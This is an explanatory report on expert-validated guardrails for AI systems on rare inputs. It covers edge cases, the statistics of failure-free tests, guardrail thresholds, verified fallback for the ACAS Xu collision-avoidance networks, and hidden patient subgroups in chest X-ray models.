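# Expert-validated guardrails for AI on rare and novel inputs

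## Edge cases, guardrails and what experts contribute

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can be right nearly all of the time and still fail often on a small set of unusual inputs, such as X-rays of patients with a chest drain. Where such failures can injure people, the organisations that build or run the system usually add guardrails, which are checks or rules outside the main model's ordinary output that can block, flag or replace that output, or pass the decision to a person. Programmers can write the code for a guardrail without knowing much medicine or aviation, but they need a domain expert, someone qualified in the field where the system operates rather than in AI, to decide what it should catch and whether it does.

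### Rare, new and merely wrong

Most of these systems learn from examples. Developers fit a model to training data and then measure it on a separate test set, but neither set includes every input the system may receive in use. An edge case is a possible input that is rare in both sets or absent from them.

Sources define "edge case" differently. BSI's *Edge case* (2022), a glossary entry from the British standards body, defines it as a single rare but plausible value within a scenario and calls a combination of such values a "corner case". *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, by the self-driving-car safety engineer Koopman, includes anything under-represented in the training data, however ordinary it looks to a person. For example, a high-visibility vest is an edge case for a car that its developers kept away from construction zones. Koopman's definition is more useful for safety work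 because the amount of data the model had to learn from is what matters.

It also includes cases that a search for strange objects would miss. A damp road after rain falls between the dry and wet roads in a training set, while a frozen road is far outside both. Some dry roads are slippery, but so few that the data may contain no example. Other edge cases contain only familiar parts. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a construction worker holding a stop sign on a pole involve the same three elements, yet the car should soon drive on in the first case and stay stopped in the second. Koopman expects such events to form a heavy tail, in which each is very unlikely but there are so many kinds that their combined risk is large.

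Rarity alone does not make a model fail. A fragile region is a set of similar inputs on which the model fails much more often than it does on average. To find one, testers usually measure the model's performance on slices, subgroups of the data that share a property, such as all X-rays from one type of scanner. Many slices turn out not to be fragile.

Rare inputs, new kinds of input and familiar inputs that the model gets wrong are different problems. More training examples may fix errors on rare inputs, but a new kind of input appears before there are any examples of it to train on. A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, cannot label a frog correctly if its only categories are "cat" and "dog". A familiar input that the model gets wrong shows no outward sign of trouble.

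*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) concludes that designers should judge a safety monitor by the wrong answers it stops. Many monitors instead look for inputs unlike the training data, on the assumption that unfamiliar inputs are unsafe. When the researchers brightened a set of small photographs step by step, one classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was built or tested on and those it receives in use. A monitor that rejected every photograph at the 80% step would throw away four correct answers for each wrong one. It would also let through errors on photographs that closely resemble the training set. In experiments with six monitors and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, the researchers found that good scores for spotting unfamiliar images can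 give a false impression of safety.

Koopman would not fully accept the distinction. On his account, if a car with no equipment fault makes a mistake, it has met an edge case, because it evidently had too little training for that situation. That definition is reasonable for someone repairing the car but less helpful for someone trying to predict failures, because the label can be applied only after the mistake.

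### How an average hides a fragile region

Suppose a model is tested on 10,000 cases, 100 of which belong to a rare group. It is right on 99% of the other 9,900 cases (9,801) and on half of the rare group (50), so its overall accuracy is 98.5%. The group makes up 1% of the cases but a third of the errors (50 of 149), and nobody could tell this from the overall accuracy. That figure would be 98.0% if the model failed on every case in the group and 99.0% if it got them all right, a difference of only one percentage point.

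A random test of 500 cases contains about five from the group. The model will fail on two or three of those and on about five of the rest, so a reviewer sees seven or eight scattered errors. Even examining the five cases separately reveals little, because with a true failure rate of 50%, a sample of five will contain at most one failure almost 20% of the time.

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), which concerns simulated survey respondents, describes overall accuracy as a weighted average dominated by the largest groups. It recommends reporting the worst group's result alongside the average, and choosing the groups before the test based on the decision at stake. Public rankings of AI models seldom do this, according to the survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026). However, a worst-group score covers only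 the groups that evaluators thought to define.

### What a test without failures proves

In 1995 surgeons were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths, and sometimes with no complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three, which the statistician Hanley had published in 1983. If none of n patients has a complication, and n is above 30, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence.

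A system with failure rate p passes one test with probability 1 − p and n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which the system has a 5% chance of passing all n, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Five hundred clean tests are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.6%, or one in 167. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests. The rule is harder to satisfy for a rare group. Showing that the model fails on fewer than 1% of the group's cases takes 300 clean tests from that group, and if the group makes up 1% of traffic, a random sample needs about 30,000 cases to include that many.

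Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. A model that produces harm once in 1,000 prompts would have a 59% chance of passing a common 520-prompt test without a failure. This figure assumes that the tests are independent, but developers often generate prompts from a few templates, so a model that handles one version tends to handle the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 30,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 8,800 independent ones.

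The shortfall matters because test sets for language models hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*). As a partial solution, Jones, Tong and colleagues estimated the probability that each query would cause a failure, rather than recording only whether it did, and extrapolated from the ten riskiest queries to much larger numbers of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. But the method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same source, so it cannot forecast failures on kinds of input that nobody sampled.

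### Why experts choose the test cases

A specialist who suspects that the AI fails on the rare group can collect 500 cases from that group instead of a random sample, and expect about 250 failures, compared with two or three in the random test.

Software engineers argued over this long before language models. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compares debug testing, in which testers look for failures, with operational testing, in which they draw inputs as real use would supply them. Debug testing works well if testers guess correctly where the faults lie. The effort is wasted if they guess wrong, or if the failures they find hardly ever occur in practice. The paper includes constructed examples of programs for which each method does better. An expert's value to a test therefore depends on knowing both where the system is likely to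 break and which failures will matter to its users.

When a specialist deliberately looks for failures, the test no longer measures the failure rate in use. Suppose the specialist tests 250 cases from the rare group and 250 others. The model fails on about 25% of this mixture, compared with 1.5% of real traffic. A statistician can correct for this by weighting each group by its share of real traffic, but only if that share is known and the cases from the rare group were drawn at random. Experts looking for failures tend to pick the most telling examples instead, and a situation that has never occurred has no known frequency.

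A test that finds no failures has the same problem. Kaur notes that such a result puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the chosen prompts to real use, since every failure could lie in a region that the test barely covers. OpenAI gives a similar warning in its report on GPT-5.5 Instant. It built the tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. In June 2026, OpenAI described a way to estimate how often behaviours will occur, by replaying recent real conversations with a new model in place of the old one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, the replay predicted the direction of change 92% of the time among behaviours whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold on release. OpenAI uses this method alongside targeted tests and red-teaming.

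An expert search for faults can still provide evidence of whether a model is safe, as well as a list of faults, provided that someone has tried the same procedure on a model known to have the fault. In Kaur's illustration, a testing campaign reports the problem 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one. A campaign that finds nothing then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. For a one-in-1,000 fault, that is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts drawn passively. Few laboratories publish the detection rate needed for this calculation.

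### The four jobs

Domain experts identify dangerous situations, write the rules, label the test cases and decide live cases. One person may do several of these tasks, though they require different skills.

The first step is to name the dangerous situations, because general-purpose filters are built to catch general-purpose harm. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski observe in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* that plausible but inaccurate medical advice contains no banned word and so looks normal to a filter. They work for an AI-governance vendor and have a commercial interest in saying so, but the observation holds. Listing these hazards takes an expert, such as a kidney specialist who knows that a dose most adults tolerate is dangerous for some patients.

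Writing rules means turning such knowledge into something a machine can apply. Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* that much of the difficulty of guardrails lies in settling the requirements, and they call for teams from several disciplines to do it. For example, before a machine can apply "Treat chest pain as urgent", someone has to specify which descriptions count, whether age changes the answer, and what the system should do next.

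Experts label test cases to supply the reference label, the answer they have agreed to count as correct. Their individual labels sometimes differ, and testers report how often they match as inter-rater agreement. The raw percentage overstates how well experts agree when one answer is rare. If two physicians each mark 10% of cases as dangerous, they would agree on 82% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. If the physicians actually agree on 91% of cases, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

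An expert who decides live cases becomes part of the running system. Koopman lists the conditions for remote helpers to work with driverless cars, and most of them apply to other systems too. The system must recognise that it needs help, which is hard because models tend to be overconfident on rare and novel inputs. The person needs enough background to understand the situation, and the time and power to change the outcome. Even then, the person may be wrong, and no later check will catch the mistake.

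*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) identifies expert time as a bottleneck. It suggests turning each review session into permanent test cases and using automated tools to pick out the outputs that most need expert review. In the ethnographic study *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), experts often struggled to help design evaluation criteria because they knew too little about how AI works. The study recommends that developers train experts and clearly define their role.

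### What a guardrail does when it acts

The most useful way to distinguish guardrails is by what happens when they trigger. Some block the input from reaching the model or the output from reaching the user. Some let the output through but flag it, which protects people only if somebody reads the flag and has time to respond. Others switch the system to a simpler or safer fallback behaviour. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives refusing to answer and asking the user to clarify as examples for a chatbot. Fallbacks need their own testing, because a behaviour that is usually safe, such as stopping a car, can sometimes be dangerous. The remaining option is to escalate the decision to a person, which brings all the difficulties of live cases.

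Designers often chain these together. The guardrails in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) inspect each action an AI agent proposes before it takes effect, then pass it, block it or send back a correction. If the agent runs out of attempts, they block the action for good and alert a person, who receives the full history. *ElephantBroker* (2026) can also hold an action until the agent supplies evidence. It combines its checks so that the safety checks can raise the level of human oversight set for a type of action but never lower it.

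### Where to set the threshold

A guardrail errs in two ways. A false positive is an action it should not have taken; a false negative is a failure to act when it should have. Many guardrails compute a score for how dangerous a case looks and act above a chosen threshold, and moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are dangerous and that a guardrail performs as follows (the figures are invented):

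| Guardrail acts at a score of | Dangerous cases caught | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 or more | 80 | 20 | 200 |
| 0.2 or more | 95 | 5 | 1,000 |

The best row depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the top row does the least harm. If a miss is ten times as harmful, the middle row does the least, and at a hundred times the bottom row does, even though more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. Because dangerous cases are rare, even a modest error rate on the harmless majority produces more false alarms than true ones, and staff who receive mostly false alarms may stop looking closely. In general, if a miss is L times as harmful as a false alarm, the guardrail should act once the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + L), which for L = 100 is just under 1%. Programmers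 can calculate this threshold, but choosing L requires a judgement about patients, passengers or the public that experts in the field are better placed to make.

The calculation also requires scores that mean the same thing for every group, which is least likely to hold for a rare group. For uncommon findings on chest X-rays, *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026) reports that training methods designed for rare categories did not determine which patients' scores fell below the threshold. It recommends that developers publish the threshold policy along with the misses in each subgroup and the extra workload.

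Better engineering can often reduce both errors at once, but it cannot always eliminate them. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for language models able to produce any text, a guardrail that makes neither error exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether a given text breaks the policy. Such an algorithm exists for a list of banned phrases. None exists for idealised policies that depend on whether a text is true, or on what a program does when it runs, so any guardrail that stops every output these policies forbid must also stop infinitely many permitted ones. The theorem sets no minimum for the average error, so a guardrail can still be accurate enough to be worth having. Amer and colleagues recommend that, instead of "the system must never", a policy of this kind should state which errors it tolerates and how often, under what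 conditions of use and against what kind of attacker, and who reviews the cases that go wrong.

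## A fallback for aircraft collision avoidance where the neural network is unproven

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It takes a few numbers describing its own aircraft and an approaching one, the intruder, and advises whether to turn. Because the system has so few inputs, engineers can divide the situations it is meant to handle into small regions and check a neural network in each. Where they cannot prove the network gives acceptable advice, the aircraft can fall back on an older method they trust.

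### From a large table to small networks

Large commercial aircraft carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible collisions. ACAS X is its planned successor, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers built a mathematical model of how encounters develop, used it to score each piece of advice in every situation, and stored the scores in a large lookup table. In flight, the system looks up the current situation and picks the advice with the best score.

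*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) lists seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. There are five possible advisories. "Clear of conflict" means the aircraft can stay on course. The other four are weak left and right turns, at 1.5 degrees per second, and strong left and right turns, at 3 degrees per second.

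The table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, while a current flight computer has 512 megabytes, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. They later replaced it with 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to loss of separation, which together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes the other five inputs and has 300 internal nodes. A node multiplies the values it receives by fixed weights, adds the results, and passes on the sum, or zero if the sum is negative.

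The networks only approximate the table, so their advice sometimes differs from it. Developers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had ended in failure, the failure rate could be as high as one in 500,000 by the rule of three, and that limit would apply only to encounters like the simulated ones.

### Proving a property for every point in a box

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property for every permitted input. An engineer writes down the property, such as "if the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn", and specifies a box, which is a range for each input. A box contains infinitely many points, so a program can't test them all. Instead, it computes the lowest and highest values each node can take anywhere in the box, layer by layer, ending with bounds on the network's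 outputs. If those bounds rule out the wrong advice, the property holds for the whole box.

Consider an invented network with two inputs, the distance to the intruder (d, in kilometres) and the closing speed (v, in kilometres per minute). It has two nodes, and advises "turn" if the score is positive and "carry on" otherwise:

a = max(0, v − d + 3)

b = max(0, v − d + 2)

score = a − b − 0.5

In the box where d is between 5 and 6 and v is between 1 and 2, v − d + 3 is never above zero, so a and b are both zero and the score is always −0.5. The bounds prove that the network's output is "carry on" throughout the box.

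The quick bounds are less helpful in the box where d is between 1 and 2. There a ranges from 2 to 4 and b from 1 to 3, so the bounds allow a score from 2 − 3 − 0.5 = −1.5 to 4 − 1 − 0.5 = 2.5. That range is too wide to show what the network advises. But a and b depend on the same inputs and cannot take those extreme values in the same situation. Both are positive everywhere in this box, so the score is (v − d + 3) − (v − d + 2) − 0.5, which is always 0.5, and the network always advises "turn".

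An engineer can tighten the bounds by cutting the box into smaller ones, or can use an exact solver, which works out which nodes are positive and which are zero. Exact solving takes a lot of computation because each node doubles the number of possible combinations, so 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

### The proofs of 2017

Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, avoided most of those combinations. It starts with a trial solution in which some nodes' outputs do not match their inputs, and repairs the mismatches one by one. It splits a node into separate positive and zero cases only after repairing that node five times. Once it had split about 10% of the nodes, the rest often needed no splitting.

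Two of the researchers, Julian and Kochenderfer, had also worked on the collision-avoidance system. The team checked ten properties, each on between one and 45 of the networks. For a distant and much slower intruder, they proved that the score for "clear of conflict" stayed within a set limit in 41 networks. These proofs took about four and a half days of computing, and the solver timed out on the other four networks. For two kinds of encounter with an intruder directly ahead, they proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict".

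Another property required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The solver found violations in 35 of the 36 networks tested, but these turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may keep advising one even when the intruder is far away. Someone who knows how the aircraft should behave has to decide whether a violation like this matters.

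Reluplex also found an error in one of the networks. When the vertical separation was large and the previous advice was "weak left", the network was supposed to advise either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again. Reluplex found an input for which the network advised neither, contradicting the table. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

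Reluplex also used ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Katz and colleagues limited the accumulated error but acknowledged that they could not fully guarantee the proofs.

### Keeping the table where the proof fails

Ten properties cover only a small part of what a collision-avoidance system has to do. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the table as the requirement. Aviation specialists had already standardised the table, so a network that always agreed with it would need no separate list of properties.

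They cut the input space into boxes along the table's grid lines, so that each corner of a box is an entry in the table. A box passed if they could prove that every advisory the network could give anywhere in it was also one that the table gives at one of its corners. For each box that did not pass, they kept the table's entries. In flight, a small program checks whether the current situation falls in one of these stored boxes. If it does, the advice comes from the table, and otherwise from the network.

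Suppose that in the invented example the table advises "turn" at distances up to 4 kilometres and "carry on" from 5 kilometres. For closing speeds between 1 and 2, the five boxes come out as follows:

| Distance (km) | Table's advice at the corners | Quick bounds on the score | Exact range of the score | Source of advice in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | turn | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 | network |
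| 2 to 3 | turn | −1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 | network |
| 3 to 4 | turn | −1.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | table |
| 4 to 5 | turn or carry on | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | network |
| 5 to 6 | carry on | −0.5 | −0.5 | network |

An intruder at 3.8 kilometres, closing at 1.1 kilometres per minute, gets a score of −0.2, so the network alone would advise "carry on". The checking program finds that this situation falls in the stored box, so the aircraft turns. The box from 4 to 5 kilometres passes a weaker test, which accepts either answer at every point because the table's advice changes somewhere inside the box. In the real system, 87% of boxes contain only one table advisory, and in those boxes the test requires exact agreement.

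To keep the problem manageable, Damour and colleagues fixed the speeds of both aircraft and considered only cases with no vertical separation left. That reduced the inputs to three and the number of boxes to 304,000. DeepPoly, a fast tool, first computed bounds in about 15 minutes. Exact solvers, including Reluplex, then took two to three days to work on the boxes DeepPoly had left undecided.

*CertifAI*, a presentation by Pagetti (2023), one of Damour's co-authors, compares networks trained in different ways. The tools proved 84% of the boxes in five days for the original ACAS Xu networks. They proved 94% in 17 hours for a version labelled "adversarial", and 92% in 26 minutes for one built with a library that limits how sharply a network's output can change. Developers can therefore train a network to be much easier to verify.

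Restoring the two speeds as inputs raised the number of boxes to more than 36 million. The adversarial version took 29 days to reach 93.4%, and the original networks would have needed more than a year. About 2.4 million boxes still depend on the table. Recording the lower and upper limits of five inputs takes 40 bytes per box, so a list of those boxes alone would occupy nearly 100 megabytes. That is far more than the networks occupy but far less than the full table.

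A false positive does little harm in this design. If the checking program switches to the table where the network would have been right, the advice is still correct by the design's own standard, and the only drawback is extra memory use. Engineers can therefore send every doubtful box to the table without balancing missed dangers against false alarms.

### A check of every grid point

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, built an open version of the design in 2026. They used two simplified systems, one for horizontal turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every point of the table's grid and stored the points where the advice was wrong, instead of proving a property for each box. The networks were right at 99.65% of points in the horizontal system and 97.77% in the vertical one.

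Even a poor network can be safe, because the stored table covers all its mistakes, but a better network needs a smaller table and so saves memory. The horizontal system needed 4.76 mebibytes (about 5 megabytes), while the vertical system needed 223 mebibytes, more than 99% of it for stored table entries.

The guarantee applies only at the grid points. A real encounter almost always falls between them, and the system rounds it to the nearest point. The horizontal grid has 41 values for the intruder's direction, about nine degrees apart on average, so rounding can change the advice near a boundary. The simplified system also assumes both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid covering the full ACAS Xu specification would have about 1.2 billion points for each network, compared with 53,792 in their version.

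### Handing over to a simpler controller

The general design is called run-time assurance in aviation. A switch selects between a complex controller, which is in control most of the time, and a simpler backup that engineers have verified. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report from June 2026, lists this design as one way to reduce the risk of using machine learning in aircraft.

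Timing the switch is usually the difficult part. If the simpler controller can only pull up and climb away, for example, it has to take over while the aircraft is still high enough to do so. A monitor must therefore predict trouble. The ACAS Xu design avoids this problem because engineers compile the list of unproven boxes before the flight, and the table can supply advice at any moment. Systems without an automatic controller to fall back on may have to ask a person, as some robotaxis do.

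### What the proof leaves out

The method depends on having few inputs. A black-and-white photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and dividing the range of each pixel in two would produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ boxes. The method also depends on a trusted alternative to the network, and nobody has a table of correct answers for all photographs or for all the questions people might ask a chatbot.

Where a trusted table does exist, the network's agreement with it does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. A collision results from a sequence of decisions and movements, but most early proofs about ACAS Xu concerned the network's answer at a single moment. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) analysed complete encounters and found some in which the compressed networks led to a collision, even assuming perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed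 advice immediately and an intruder that flew straight. The hybrid design would correct advice that departs from the table, but not mistakes in the table itself.

A proof also assumes the sensor readings are correct. In the invented example, if the intruder is 3.5 kilometres away but the sensor reports 5.5, the system advises "carry on", which was proven correct for an intruder at 5.5 kilometres. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) therefore requires developers to show that the assumptions in their mathematical model are valid for both the network and its surroundings. To do this, developers need people who know how the sensors fail and how aircraft actually fly.

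### Larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have built faster tools since 2017, but the basic difficulty remains. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of verification methods for aircraft collision avoidance, which found none that could both settle every question and handle large problems. As recently as November 2026, *Conv-Reluplex* extended the 2017 method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images.

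Much of the research concerns a narrower property, local robustness, which *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (König, 2025) describes as a highly diverse field. A network is locally robust at a particular input if small changes to that input leave its answer the same. Katz and colleagues had tested this at five inputs for one ACAS Xu network. At one of them, they proved that changes of up to 0.025 in the network's units never altered the advice, but when they allowed changes of up to 0.05, they found one that did. This kind of proof covers only a known input and its close neighbours, so it does not help engineers find a dangerous situation that nobody has thought of.

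### Aviation rules for machine learning

Existing standards for aircraft software assume that people design the software and can trace each part of the code to a requirement. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) explains that this assumption fails for a neural network, because its detailed design comes from training. The two standards bodies are writing a new standard for machine learning, which they hoped to publish in June 2026. In early December, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of December 31.

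The first edition would cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Aviation grades equipment from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. The draft would also exclude levels A and B, so a collision-avoidance network would probably fall outside it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work alongside them, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation in 2026. In June 2026, EASA released draft guidance that extends to reinforcement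 learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and to systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

EASA (2026) suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions". Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid point would meet several of the agency's existing objectives. One is a limit on how much worse a model may perform on new inputs than on its training data, and if developers have checked every grid point, the grid contains no new inputs.

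The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. Unlike its European counterpart, the roadmap gave no dates for when AI might reach particular stages of use (Weitering, 2024, *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*). Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future* reports that the agency prefers to develop its approach from individual uses. The June 2026 US report on airborne systems still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

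## Finding the patient groups a chest X-ray model fails

Engineers checked ACAS Xu box by box, but they cannot do that with a chest X-ray model, so researchers look for groups of patients on whom it fails unusually often. The best-known example involves pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in which air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. It can be fatal if untreated, and the standard treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is usually easy to see on later X-rays.

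### The patients without a drain

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a copy of a well-known model that checks X-rays for 14 conditions. Its training and test images came from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed were in patients without a chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, also a radiologist, then labelled the collapsed lungs in the test set by whether a drain was present, and the team scored the model on each group separately.

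They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a random X-ray showing the condition a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They also reported how often the model's alarms were correct.

| Collapsed lungs in the test set | Share of cases | AUC | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 80% | 0.94 | 90% |
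| Without a drain | 20% | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published figure for this kind of model, so nothing looked wrong. But that average mostly reflected patients whose collapsed lung had already been drained. Doctors already know about those cases, so the model is most useful for untreated patients, the group it handled worst.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification. A category such as "pneumothorax" contains distinct, unlabelled subgroups, and the model does much worse on some of them.

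### Why the drain became a shortcut

Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the label. The labels recorded whether a patient had a collapsed lung, and most patients who did also had a drain. A drain is easier to see than the edge of a collapsed lung, which may be only a faint line, so the model could score well by detecting drains. This is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on something that accompanies the disease in the data but is not a sign of it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, including pen marks beside skin lesions and the position of patients X-rayed for COVID-19.

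A test at a Munich hospital showed how much a shortcut can distort a model's score. *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues, 2021) used X-rays of patients lying on their backs. About 75% of those with a collapsed lung had a tube in the chest, compared with 13% of those without. When the researchers compared patients who had both a collapsed lung and a tube with patients who had neither, an early version of their model had an AUC of up to 0.856. When only the patients without a collapsed lung had tubes, the model could not tell the groups apart.

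Newer models may have the same weakness. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, which learned from both X-rays and medical text. Its AUC was 0.840 for images with drains and 0.812 for images without. This gap is small, but the researchers appear to have compared patients with drains only against other patients with drains, and a drain can't help a model tell patients apart when they all have one. The labels also missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers examined by eye.

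Shortcuts can also make one problem look like another. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen et al., 2024) points out that a model's reliance on chest drains can explain why it performs differently on men and women. A hospital that checked results only by sex might see the gap without finding its cause.

### Listing groups and reviewing errors

An expert can list the important subgroups in advance and label them in the test set. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues did this for a hip-fracture model with an AUC of 0.994. The model caught 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those across the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of subtle ones. The test set had only 38 subtle fractures, so the model missed about four of them.

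Such a list takes a long time to label and covers only the groups its author thought of. New treatments and devices can also make it out of date.

Reviewing errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, can reveal a group that nobody had listed. But the reviewer has to recognise the pattern, and a rare group produces few errors to recognise it from. The pattern with the drains was fairly easy to spot because drains are visible and patients without them made up a fifth of the collapsed-lung cases.

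An expert has to judge whether a model's worse performance on a patient group matters. A model for detecting abnormalities in limb X-rays had an AUC of 0.91 overall but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter to patients, because the disease is rarely unexpected and seldom causes rapid complications.

They also tried forming the groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts points into a chosen number of clusters by distance. They applied it to the values the model computes for each image just before its answer. In the cluster with many errors, 17% of the collapsed lungs had drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors. A radiologist comparing the two would have a good chance of noticing the difference. On the limb X-rays, however, the clusters did not separate the known subgroups. The researchers also ignored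 clusters of 100 images or fewer, so this search could not have found a very small group.

### How Domino groups and names errors

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, developed a more elaborate clustering method with three steps.

Domino first gives each image an embedding, a list of numbers that serves as its position in a space. The embeddings come from a separate model trained on images paired with text, such as X-rays and their reports, so an image and a phrase that describes it end up close together.

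It then sorts the images into clusters. Each cluster has a typical position, a typical mix of correct labels and a typical mix of answers from the model under test. Domino calculates how well an image fits a cluster as follows, where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B:

P(cluster) × P(position | cluster) × [P(correct label | cluster) × P(model's answer | cluster)]^γ

The method adjusts the clusters until they fit the images as well as possible. The user chooses γ, which sets how much the model's errors affect the clustering. If γ is zero, errors have no effect and each cluster contains images with similar content. If it is very large, each cluster contains images with the same kind of error, even if they have nothing else in common. A value in between might produce a cluster of X-rays that show collapsed lungs without chest drains and that the model misclassified as healthy.

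Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It takes the average position of the cluster's images, subtracts the average position of their class, and finds the phrase that best matches the remainder. For example, in a space with two dimensions, one for signs of a collapsed lung and one for tubes, all images of collapsed lungs might average (0.8, 0.5) and the cluster (0.8, −0.4). The remainder is then (0, −0.9). Domino multiplies this by each phrase's position, number by number, and adds the results. "Collapsed lung", at (1, 0), scores 0. "No tube", at (0, −1), scores 0.9, so Domino uses "no tube" as the description.

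To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues planted 1,235 weak slices in collections of photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They made some kinds of examples rare, gave others wrong labels, and linked others to a misleading feature. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase named the slice correctly in roughly 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of slice.

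Domino did less well on slices caused by a misleading feature, such as a chest drain. In photographs, a basic method that sorts images by correct label and model answer did better than Domino on these slices. Since Domino missed almost two-thirds of the planted slices overall, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is safe. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn of "a false sense of security" and recommend also running standard tests on accurately labelled data.

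### Clusters that are too small or hard to explain

Later researchers have tried to make the clusters easier to interpret. *LADDER* (2024) argues that Domino's clusters are often incoherent. It relies more on language and reports a 50% improvement over earlier methods on medical images.

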